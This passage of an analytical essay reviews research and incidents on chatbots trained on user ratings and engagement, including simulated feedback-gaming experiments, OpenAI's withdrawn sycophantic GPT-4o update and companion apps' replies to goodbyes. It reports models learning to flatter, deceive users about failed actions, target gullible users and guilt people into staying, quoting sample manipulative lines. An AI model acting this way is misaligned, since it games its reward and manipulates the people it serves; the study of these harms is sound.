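The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers wrote the gameable preferences themselves, much as Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote their polarisation rule. In the overspending setting, the instructions for rating replies stated that gameable users would like the chatbot to affirm their overspending. The booking chatbot's instructions stated that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one. The model had the same instructions before training and mostly behaved well, so the instructions don't explain the change, but they may have made the tactic easier to find.

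Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the simulation are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and harmful actions that reliably turn out well. They say they wanted to show what can happen, not how often it does. They also argue that the 2% result makes realism less important, because if even a small minority of real users rate replies in this way, a model could learn to target them. They add that repeating the experiment on real people would be expensive and, in settings such as drug addiction, possibly unethical. They cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on people's judgements taught models to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right.

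The reply is convincing about the size of the minority, and such people probably exist, since studies find that many real users prefer flattering responses. However, the simulated users also rated every response, and did so consistently. Real ratings are rare and often careless, which could hide a pattern among 2% of users. A large service might still collect enough ratings to reveal it. If people rated one message in a thousand, 100 million messages a day would yield 100,000 ratings, of which 2,000 would come from that 2%.

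Williams and colleagues also tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable, and the models were not significantly more harmful than those trained on one or two turns. The experiment therefore shows a nearly myopic system exploiting preferences that users already have, rather than one making people more dependent over weeks so that they give better ratings later. This is why the researchers chose the term "feedback gaming" over "feedback tampering", which suggests a deeper and more lasting change in the user.

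The same training also made Google's Gemma-2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, much more harmful, so the results were not peculiar to one model. This happened even though the researchers had spent less effort tuning the training for Gemma-2.

The paper suggests that Chai's engagement training could have produced the replies that the Belgian man received before his death, because they resemble the chatbots' replies in the experiment. This is possible, but the resemblance doesn't prove it. The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for flattering users is a closer real-world parallel to the experiment, because its training used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users.

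### Training models to win over an audience

Later experiments simulated audiences instead of individual users. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 readers who chose the one they preferred. Training then made the model more likely to write the winning version. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the readers thought of each version.

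With text feedback, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained model in about 57.5% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged before and after this training:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading product claims | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist election messages | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
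| Disinformation in election messages | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Posts encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Nine of the ten figures rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The paper's best-known number, a 188.6% increase in Qwen's disinformation on social media, is a rise from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's disinformation on social media fell by more than a quarter, even though its posts also became more popular.

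Some of the differences are too small to mean much. Each task used 1,024 test items, so if a model wrote one message for each, Qwen's misleading product claims rose from about 9 to 13. With a simpler training method, the rate rose to 1.43% but Qwen's sales improved by only 0.08 percentage points, so misleading readers can't have won much more of their approval. Fine-tuning a model on its own writing may make it slightly less accurate regardless of what readers prefer. Training another model on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the rise came from this effect.

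El and Zou also checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This suggests the simulated readers' tastes were reasonably realistic, at least for shopping.

### Rewards from real users

Meta's experiment with "love" reactions used real users and produced milder forms of some of the effects seen in simulation. According to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, people gave this reaction to only about 0.1% of messages, but that was enough for the reward model to predict how often new models would receive it. Training made the chatbot more cheerful. Reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

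The version with the heavier weight on love reactions also scored 16% lower for helpfulness, compared with 4% lower for the moderate version, and both did worse on safety. The reward model tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give love reactions to refusals. Meta's researchers tried filtering such examples out of the training data, but this helped only marginally, so they relied on a separate reward for safety instead.

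The training data help explain the chatbot's unnecessary goodbyes. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart, and their share rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version with the heavier weight. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

These results show a real chatbot learning superficial ways to please people, but they are not evidence that it learned to target vulnerable users. Such evidence would require comparing how it treated different people.

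### When the model cannot tell who wants flattery

In Williams and colleagues' main experiment, the profiles helped the model recognise gameable users. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied what happens when users don't reveal what they want. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to improve the mood of simulated users who brought it a problem. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied their share from 0% to 50%.

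The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The original model told 34% of the posters whom readers had judged to be at fault that they weren't in the wrong, without naming any fault of theirs. Training without validation-seeking users left this figure at 34–36%. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of such users raised it by 3 to 4 points.

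The model also endorsed blameless posters more often, and the gap between the two groups did not shrink, so it had not become worse at judging who was at fault. It had become more willing to endorse everyone, including people who asked it to be honest and say directly if they were wrong. Among posters at fault, endorsements rose by 11 points for those who made this request and by 13 points for those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

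When users' wishes were visible during training, the model behaved much as it had in the study by Williams and colleagues. After training, it endorsed at least 96% of posters who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and was less likely than before to endorse other posters who were at fault.

The calculation with invented ratings would predict no change when the users who want flattery are a hidden minority, because everyone else would penalize it, but in this experiment they mostly didn't. The model rarely challenged anyone during training, so the reward seldom reflected that some users would have preferred to be challenged.

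If the effect is proportional to the share of such users, it would raise endorsements by less than one percentage point when they make up 2% of users and the chatbot can't see their traits. When the chatbot could see those traits, 2% was enough for it to learn strongly harmful behaviour towards that group. Giving the chatbot information about users therefore concentrates the harm on fewer people and makes it worse for them.

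Only the mix of users differed between training runs, so training on approval from users who wanted validation must have caused the extra endorsements. Comparing one model before and after training would give weaker evidence about the cause. The effect also persisted when the reward came from a judge that rated the whole conversation without knowing what the user wanted.

The experiment used only one small model and simulated users. Zhang and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in publicly released models that other developers had trained to be empathetic. Five of the six usable models were more likely than the models they were built from to endorse posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. One of them, Kardia-R1, endorsed 64% of these posters, compared with 30% for its original. These models differ from their originals in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the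 cause. The researchers had predicted that two particular models would both show the effect, but only one clearly did. As in the earlier experiment, scores on standard sycophancy tests hardly changed.

### What newer models and methods change

The simulated experiments used models with at most 27 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the chatbots most people use in late 2026. A stronger model should be better at inferring a user's traits from a conversation and at finding tactics that a judge such as GPT-4o-mini would miss, but it may also have had better safety training. The Gemma results provide no evidence that size alone protects a model, but they can't establish what would happen with a much larger one.

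Chatbots also have more information about their users than they used to. The profiles in therapy talk imitated a memory feature that OpenAI had introduced for ChatGPT in 2024. With such a feature, a model trained on user ratings can have a record that someone is lonely or easily persuaded before a conversation starts. That makes its situation less like the one Zhang and colleagues studied and more like the one in which 2% was enough.

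Training over several turns has become more practical. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task, and rewarded the model based on the user's mood at the end of a conversation. Rewards that arrive after days or weeks are harder to use. Meta's researchers warn that retention can be much harder to predict from a chatbot's replies than emoji reactions are.

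Some of the harm comes from asking for feedback too early. *RLHS* (2025) tests a remedy in which evaluators rate a chatbot's advice after seeing a simulation of what happens once the conversation ends. In three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, training on these ratings produced advice that served users better than training on immediate ratings, and satisfaction stayed high. The method should work well against a chatbot that falsely claims to have booked a flight, because the evaluator would see the user arrive at the airport without a ticket. It would help less with a user who still wants a chatbot to approve of their gambling after seeing the consequences.

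## The ChatGPT update that was withdrawn for flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train the model, much as Williams and colleagues had done with simulated users the year before. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI published two accounts of what it thought had gone wrong, and journalists later spoke to many of the people involved.

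### How the rewards were mixed

The longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company updates a model. It first trains the model on examples of good responses, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI weights each signal, and the weights shape how the finished model behaves.

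The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company doesn't say what the primary signal measured or how the changes weakened it.

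A sum of two signals shows how harmless-looking changes can combine badly. Let $p$ be a reply's score on the primary signal, $u$ its score for user ratings, and $w$ the weight on ratings. The reward is

$$R = (1-w)\,p + w\,u$$

Suppose someone asks about a poor business plan. An honest reply scores 0.80 on the primary signal and 0.60 for ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.60 and 0.90. Now make two changes. The first gives ratings a weight of 0.3. The second makes the primary signal slightly worse at spotting flattery, so that it scores the flattering reply 0.70. (All these numbers are invented.)

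| | Reward for honest reply | Reward for flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Ratings added | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Primary signal worse at spotting flattery | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Both changes | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The honest reply gets the higher reward after either change alone, but the lower one after both. A company that tested each change separately would therefore approve both. The final gap is only 0.02, but as in the goodbye example, RL can turn a small gap in reward into a large change in behaviour.

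### Five days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Their New York Times investigation was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

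Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly without retraining. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The problem was more serious than the jokes about cereal suggested. OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. It said this raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, but didn't say how often it happened. People of all kinds seem to have received the praise, so the episode looks more like the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which a model became more willing to endorse everyone, than like the targeting of a gullible 2%. OpenAI found that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases,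 but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### Why the review let it through

OpenAI ran four kinds of check before a launch. Its offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered personality as well as skills such as maths and coding, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests focused on what malicious users could do with the model, so they were poorly suited to catching a model that harms well-meaning users by agreeing with them. In the A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

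The fourth check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff spend time talking to the model. Some of them said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have supported their impression, although its researchers were already studying emotional reliance. The company had to weigh a few people's impressions against good results from the other checks, and it launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

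The two accounts differ on how clearly testers had identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found the update too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If that is right, the testers had identified the problem fairly precisely. OpenAI could also have tested for it, since its competitor Anthropic had developed a test in 2022.

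Oddly, the test group liked a model that so many people then ridiculed. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. Flattery may also work better in a small test, because people who are told their idea is brilliant have little reason to doubt it until they see online that ChatGPT has told many others the same thing. Nobody has published data that would test either explanation.

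### How much the ratings explain

The thumbs-up ratings used to train the update are user feedback, not a measure of engagement, because a reply can earn a thumbs-up and still end the conversation. The update therefore doesn't prove that training on engagement makes chatbots manipulative, though people often cite it as proof.

It is also uncertain how much of the flattery came from the ratings. OpenAI wrote only that each of several changes "may have played a part", and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable responses. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined the update reached a firmer conclusion, that its training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. OpenAI could check this by retraining the model with one change removed at a time and comparing the results, but it has not published such a comparison.

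Training on user ratings may not have been entirely new either. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be training on them for the first time, since it had been collecting them for years. Yet OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as part of how the company ordinarily teaches its models. Perhaps the ratings had affected earlier training less directly.

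GPT-4o had learned from users' preferences before April. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies and asks which is better. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), attributes much of the model's popularity to training on these choices, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. In passages quoted by the blogger ziyunli, people involved in the training recall that early versions that were trained heavily on such signals were not much better at science or reasoning. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates because people liked the results, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

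This makes it less likely that the new signal was the only cause, as do reports that the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI described that version, released in late March, as more balanced, but it was still sycophantic according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and Altman said at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI didn't go back to an older version because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. In March, Altman and other leaders had also begun to receive strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The April update seems to have strengthened an existing tendency enough for it to be widely noticed.

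### The users who came back every day

Engagement became a factor later, when OpenAI chose which version to release. Its engineers had made many candidates, kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and then tried these on users in A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. HH became the April update.

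OpenAI confirms that its A/B tests look at usage patterns along with ratings and side-by-side preferences. It attributes the decision to launch only to positive signals from users who had tried the model, and doesn't mention how many people came back each day. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by then, the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success inside the company.

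The process had two stages, as at Chai and Meta. RL rewarded single replies partly for pleasing users, and OpenAI then chose among the resulting models partly by whether people returned. Choosing from a handful of models is weak selection compared with RL and could not have created the flattery, but it could favour the most flattering candidate. Here OpenAI apparently gave the return rate more weight than the judgement of the people who had noticed the problem. But the A/B test could not show whether users returned more often to HH because of its praise. HH differed from the other candidates in several ways, and people may have come back because it remembered more about them or knew more recent facts.

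In August 2025 OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it doesn't aim to hold people's attention or measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, on the grounds that this shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That argument is reasonable when people return for help with something like reading their lab results, but weaker when they return because they have nobody else to talk to.

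In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Like the months-long averages that XiaoIce's team used, this should discourage praise that people soon tire of, but not behaviour that makes them attached to the chatbot.

### Attachment to GPT-4o

OpenAI learned how attached some users were to GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older model from ChatGPT. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, it reversed the removal within 24 hours after an overwhelming number of requests from paying customers. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. OpenAI (2026) wrote that some subscribers had needed time to move work to the new model, such as generating creative ideas, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

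The company now had a safer model that some of its users liked less. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he told staff the new version wasn't connecting with users, and that he linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year. In December Altman issued a "code red" memo that called for "better use of user signals", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. Futurism takes this to mean more engagement, even if that makes the model more sycophantic. But the phrase could also mean giving user signals less weight where they favour flattery.

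OpenAI says that feedback from people who wanted GPT-4o back directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that it added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. The users most attached to the old model therefore influenced its successors, this time through the company's decisions rather than a reward signal. A warmer model isn't necessarily more sycophantic, since a chatbot can be friendly and still tell someone that their business plan is bad.

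OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Sources' *OpenAI’s 4o Valentine’s breakup* puts this at roughly 800,000 people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. The real number was probably smaller, because fewer people use ChatGPT on any one day than in a week. Some GPT-4o users signed petitions and wrote open letters. Others tried to build their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. OpenAI continued to offer the model to software developers after the removal, according to its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

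### Testing for sycophancy

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B tests looked good, and to add tests for sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the launch, describes a further step, in which the company scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. In the invented example, this would lower the flattering reply's score of 0.76, and any penalty above 0.02 would leave the honest reply with the higher score.

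GPT-4o scored 0.145 on a fixed set of messages that could elicit flattery, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, and a GPT-5 model that reasons before it answers scored 0.040. Lower scores are better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

The results from real traffic are more convincing because nobody picked those conversations in advance. All the figures still depend on OpenAI's own judgement of what counts as sycophantic, and a model trained against a sycophancy score may learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery the score detects. GPT-4o-mini's vetoes had this weakness in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

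### Testing for emotional reliance

A model can stop flattering people and still encourage them to depend on it. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models. The test measures how a model responds to people who show signs of an exclusive attachment to it at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI wants the model to encourage these people to stay in contact with others.

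The August version of GPT-5, which OpenAI had already trained against sycophancy, did what the company wanted in only 50% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations. An updated version reached 97%. OpenAI estimated that undesired responses of this kind had fallen by about 80% in real use.

Mental health clinicians who reviewed 507 responses found a smaller improvement. They judged that the updated GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, so more than half of the problem remained in those conversations. The comparison uses a different baseline, so it doesn't contradict the automated result, but it suggests that 97% overstates the improvement. Across the mental health topics they reviewed, any two clinicians reached the same verdict 71–77% of the time.

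OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it in a given week. The company warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change a lot. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found GPT-5 much better than its predecessor in simulated mental health crises, but it still had trouble responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

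The company has since replaced its fixed conversations with simulated users who react to what the model writes, which should catch problems that develop slowly. It counts the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. A separate test uses difficult examples involving teenagers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August 2026, gives these scores for emotional reliance, where 1 is perfect:

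| Model | Simulated users | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.987 | – |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.965 | 0.927 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.988 | 0.944 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.989 | 0.937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.961 | 0.921 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 0.965 | 0.927 |

The share of messages that broke the policy rose from 1.1% with the June model to 3.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI regards the two models as comparable on this test because the difference was not statistically significant. It also saw no increase in undesired responses when it tried the new model on real users. The test conversations are deliberately hard, so the rates in ordinary use should be much lower. Still, the scores haven't improved steadily from one model to the next. The same report has no section on sycophancy, the problem that had led OpenAI to promise better tests.

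In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance, both with simulated users and in the test for teenagers. OpenAI's policy is that its models should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age.

The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, objects that OpenAI's tests of mental health and emotional reliance check only for policy violations. A chatbot can become more ingratiating without breaking any rule. The simulated therapy chatbot became harmful through small steps of this kind, despite a judge's vetoes. To catch such a drift, OpenAI would have to publish how warm and agreeable each new model is and how much it tries to prolong conversations, including in replies that its policies allow.

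## How companion apps respond when users say goodbye

Outside researchers don't need the companies' help to study one way chatbots prolong conversations, because they can say goodbye and read the reply. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), De Freitas and two colleagues did this with leading companion apps. More than a third of the replies contained what they call emotional manipulation. In experiments, such replies kept people in the conversation longer, but people did not enjoy it more.

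### The audit

The researchers said goodbye 200 times to each of six apps. They opened a new account or conversation each time, so that the app couldn't draw on earlier chats. After four replies from the chatbot they sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the answer. Two people then sorted the manipulative answers into six tactics:

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
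|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect (guilt and neediness) | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm and says, "No, you're not going." | 13% |
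| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user had not mentioned leaving | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. At least one tactic appeared in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, a mental health and wellness app, produced none in 200 attempts. Zero in 200 would be unlikely if its true rate were above about 1.5%.

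In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas said manipulative replies were much more common than anyone on the team had expected. The count depends on what is considered manipulation. The largest category, premature exit, includes replies like "You're leaving already?", which a polite host might also say. The two harshest tactics, emotional neglect and restraint, appeared in at most 13% of the five apps' replies. But the chatbots sent these replies after only four exchanges, so they were not responding to a long relationship.

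A preliminary study of three apps found that nearly a quarter of users say goodbye before they leave, and that they are more likely to do so after longer conversations. Most users would therefore never trigger the apps' replies to a goodbye.

### What the replies did to people

For their first experiment, the researchers built a companion called Jessie on OpenAI's GPT-4, and 1,161 adults talked to it for 15 minutes. Each participant then sent a farewell and received one of six fixed messages at random. One was a friendly goodbye, and the others used the first five tactics in the table. Participants could then leave by pressing a button or carry on for up to ten minutes. They received a small bonus for the extra time but didn't know about it in advance.

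In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange on a fictional app that ended with one of the same five messages or a neutral one. They rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the two experiments:

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
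| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

All five tactics made people stay longer and write more. The study's best-known figure, an increase of up to 14 times in messages, applies only to the fear-of-missing-out tactic. It is so large partly because people who got a friendly goodbye wrote almost nothing. The absolute gain was about 3.4 messages and 82 seconds, which is small compared with the roughly 150 messages in a typical session on Chai.

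Still, it is enough to create an incentive like the one in the invented goodbye example. The gap between an ordinary goodbye and emotional neglect was 0.7 messages, smaller than the 1.2 assumed in the example. The gap for the "one more thing" reply was nearly three times as large as assumed.

Many of the extra messages were further attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant sent at least one more message after saying goodbye, and in 75% of them the participant repeated that they were going. A message like "You can't stop me" counts as engagement just as much as a question about Jessie's day.

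Another experiment, with 1,160 people, tested whether the effect of appealing to fear of missing out depends on how well people know the chatbot. The tactic worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. Some people spend months with a companion, so this result provides little evidence about how the other tactics work in an established relationship.

### Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment

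Participants also rated how angry, curious and guilty they had felt when they read the reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy talking further. The researchers then ran a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. In this case, the reply would make someone curious, and that curiosity would make them write more.

Curiosity helped explain why people sent more messages, wrote more words and stayed longer when the app used fear of missing out. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words for all five tactics, but not the extra time, perhaps because people wrote a quick complaint and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

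I would put limited weight on the mediation analysis. The researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the participants' feelings, which participants rated after the extra conversation. Someone who had just sent five more messages might conclude that they must have been curious. The later experiment with 1,160 people gives better evidence because it compares the average feelings of randomly assigned groups. Replies that appealed to fear of missing out raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but did not significantly change enjoyment, which was about 57 with or without them.

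The finding on guilt is less informative because, as the researchers expected, few people feel guilty about leaving a chatbot they met 15 minutes ago. The researchers also didn't ask about politeness, which seems to have mattered. In the conversations they read, 54% of people who continued after the emotional neglect message replied courteously, and one participant reassured the chatbot, Jessie, that it had been "more than enough".

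### What the tactics cost the company

The harsher tactics, restraint and emotional neglect, raised people's intention to quit by 28 and 24 points respectively. Restraint also raised their intention to criticise the app to others from 35 to 67, and their agreement that the company deserved a lawsuit from 17 to 37. Appealing to the fear of missing out had no significant effect on any of these ratings.

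These are reactions to a single exchange on a fictional app, and nobody measured whether real users left. If the pattern holds, though, optimising for retention instead of the number of messages would not solve the problem. It would tend to remove the needy replies and keep the "one more thing" replies, which get the most engagement and have no measured penalty.

De Freitas told the journalist Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at noticing manipulation when a chatbot uses fear of missing out. In his own data, however, participants did rate a fear-of-missing-out message as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, though they didn't hold it against the company. He also reports that curiosity prolongs conversations less when people sense an intent to manipulate them, so learning to recognise the tactic may give some protection.

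### Love and sentience in very long conversations

The farewell experiments lasted minutes, but *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations that went on for months. It covers 19 people who, by their own account or their family's, suffered psychological harm from a chatbot. All their logs showed signs of delusional thinking, and one of the users died by suicide. Most of the 391,562 messages were exchanged with ChatGPT running GPT-4o, so the study is mainly evidence about a general assistant, not companion apps.

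The researchers used a language model to label each message for features such as romantic interest or a claim by the chatbot to be sentient. Such claims, which include statements that the chatbot has emotions, made up 21% of chatbot messages and appeared in all but one of the logs. For each feature, the researchers then fitted this regression:

$$\log(\text{messages remaining}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \beta_2 t + \varepsilon$$

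Here $x$ is 1 if a message has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, $t$ is the fraction of the conversation already over, and $\varepsilon$ is what the other terms don't explain. Because the outcome is a logarithm, $e^{\beta_1}$ is a ratio. If $\beta_1$ is 0.7, messages with the feature have about twice as many messages after them as other messages at the same relative position.

The ratio was more than 2 for romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot expressed it, and more than 1.5 for the chatbot's claims to be sentient. The regression can't show that declarations of love keep people talking.

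One reason is that it compares messages at the same relative position in their conversations. Halfway through any conversation, the number of messages remaining is half the total length, so the comparison mostly shows whether romantic messages occur in longer conversations. Suppose people become affectionate only after 200 messages, and affection has no effect on when they stop. Every affectionate message would then belong to a conversation of more than 200 messages, and the regression would still produce a large ratio.

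One participant accounts for 31% of all the messages, and two together account for almost half. The researchers allowed for this in the margins of error, but the ratio itself could still be large simply because the people who fall in love with a chatbot are also the ones who talk to it most, and loneliness could cause both.

Moore and colleagues say that romantic messages may either promote heavy use or result from it, although they make the stronger claim in their conclusion that relational themes "promoted" extremely long conversations. They found that the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express romantic interest within three messages of the user doing so, and 3.9 times more likely to imply that it was sentient. This suggests that the chatbot often followed the user's lead, but the baseline includes all conversations, even those about work or physics. Romantic messages would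 cluster in certain conversations even if no message prompted the next.

To establish cause, researchers would have to vary the chatbot's reply at random, as De Freitas and his colleagues did with farewells. When a user expresses affection, one version could return it and another could respond kindly without claiming feelings. Running this experiment on people who are already delusional would be hard to justify, so it would need healthy volunteers and careful limits.

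### Why an apparent need is hard to ignore

A chatbot that claims to be lonely gives the user a reason to care for it. The sociologist Sherry Turkle described this effect in the 1990s, when children and adults became attached to the Tamagotchi, a toy with a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. Karpas recounts Turkle's argument that the debate about whether machines understand anything missed the point, because people respond to something that asks for care whether or not it understands. Michal Luria, who studies chatbots at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that almost all users know they are talking to an AI, but that knowing this doesn't change how their brains respond.

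Unlike most objects of affection, AI companions also comfort the user. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises a 2026 working paper in which De Freitas argues that people feel responsible for a companion because it appears both to give care and to need it. In one study he cites, Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member. "Please don't leave, I need you" would presumably have a stronger effect in that relationship than it had coming from Jessie.

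Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, offer a broader classification than the six farewell tactics. They define such a pattern as a design that exploits people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that they act in the product's interests rather than their own. They describe seven:

- baiting the user into arguments
- isolating them from other people
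- manufacturing intimacy, for example through invented confessions
- endlessly coaxing them to continue
- soliciting care
- validating them excessively
- gaslighting, or making them doubt their own judgement

The examples come from interviews with people in romantic relationships with AI, the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and the researchers' own test conversations on Character.AI. One user said her companion would suddenly write things like "Don't abandon me" in the middle of a cheerful chat. Sometimes she comforted it, and sometimes she pressed the button for a different reply, which made her feel bad, as if she had erased what it said. This is a problem for Chai's "no retry" label, because if users feel too guilty to press the button, the reward model would be trained to count the plea as a success.

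Another user complained that arguments with a chatbot quickly used up the free messages, after which the app prompted the user to pay. A company can therefore profit from an argument even if the user hates it.

In their position paper, Hiniker and colleagues don't report how common each pattern is, and some of their categories are very broad. "Endless coaxing" includes a companion that pleads with someone to break their curfew, but also an assistant that offers more ideas for cooking potatoes, which is at worst a minor nuisance.

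### Where the tactics come from

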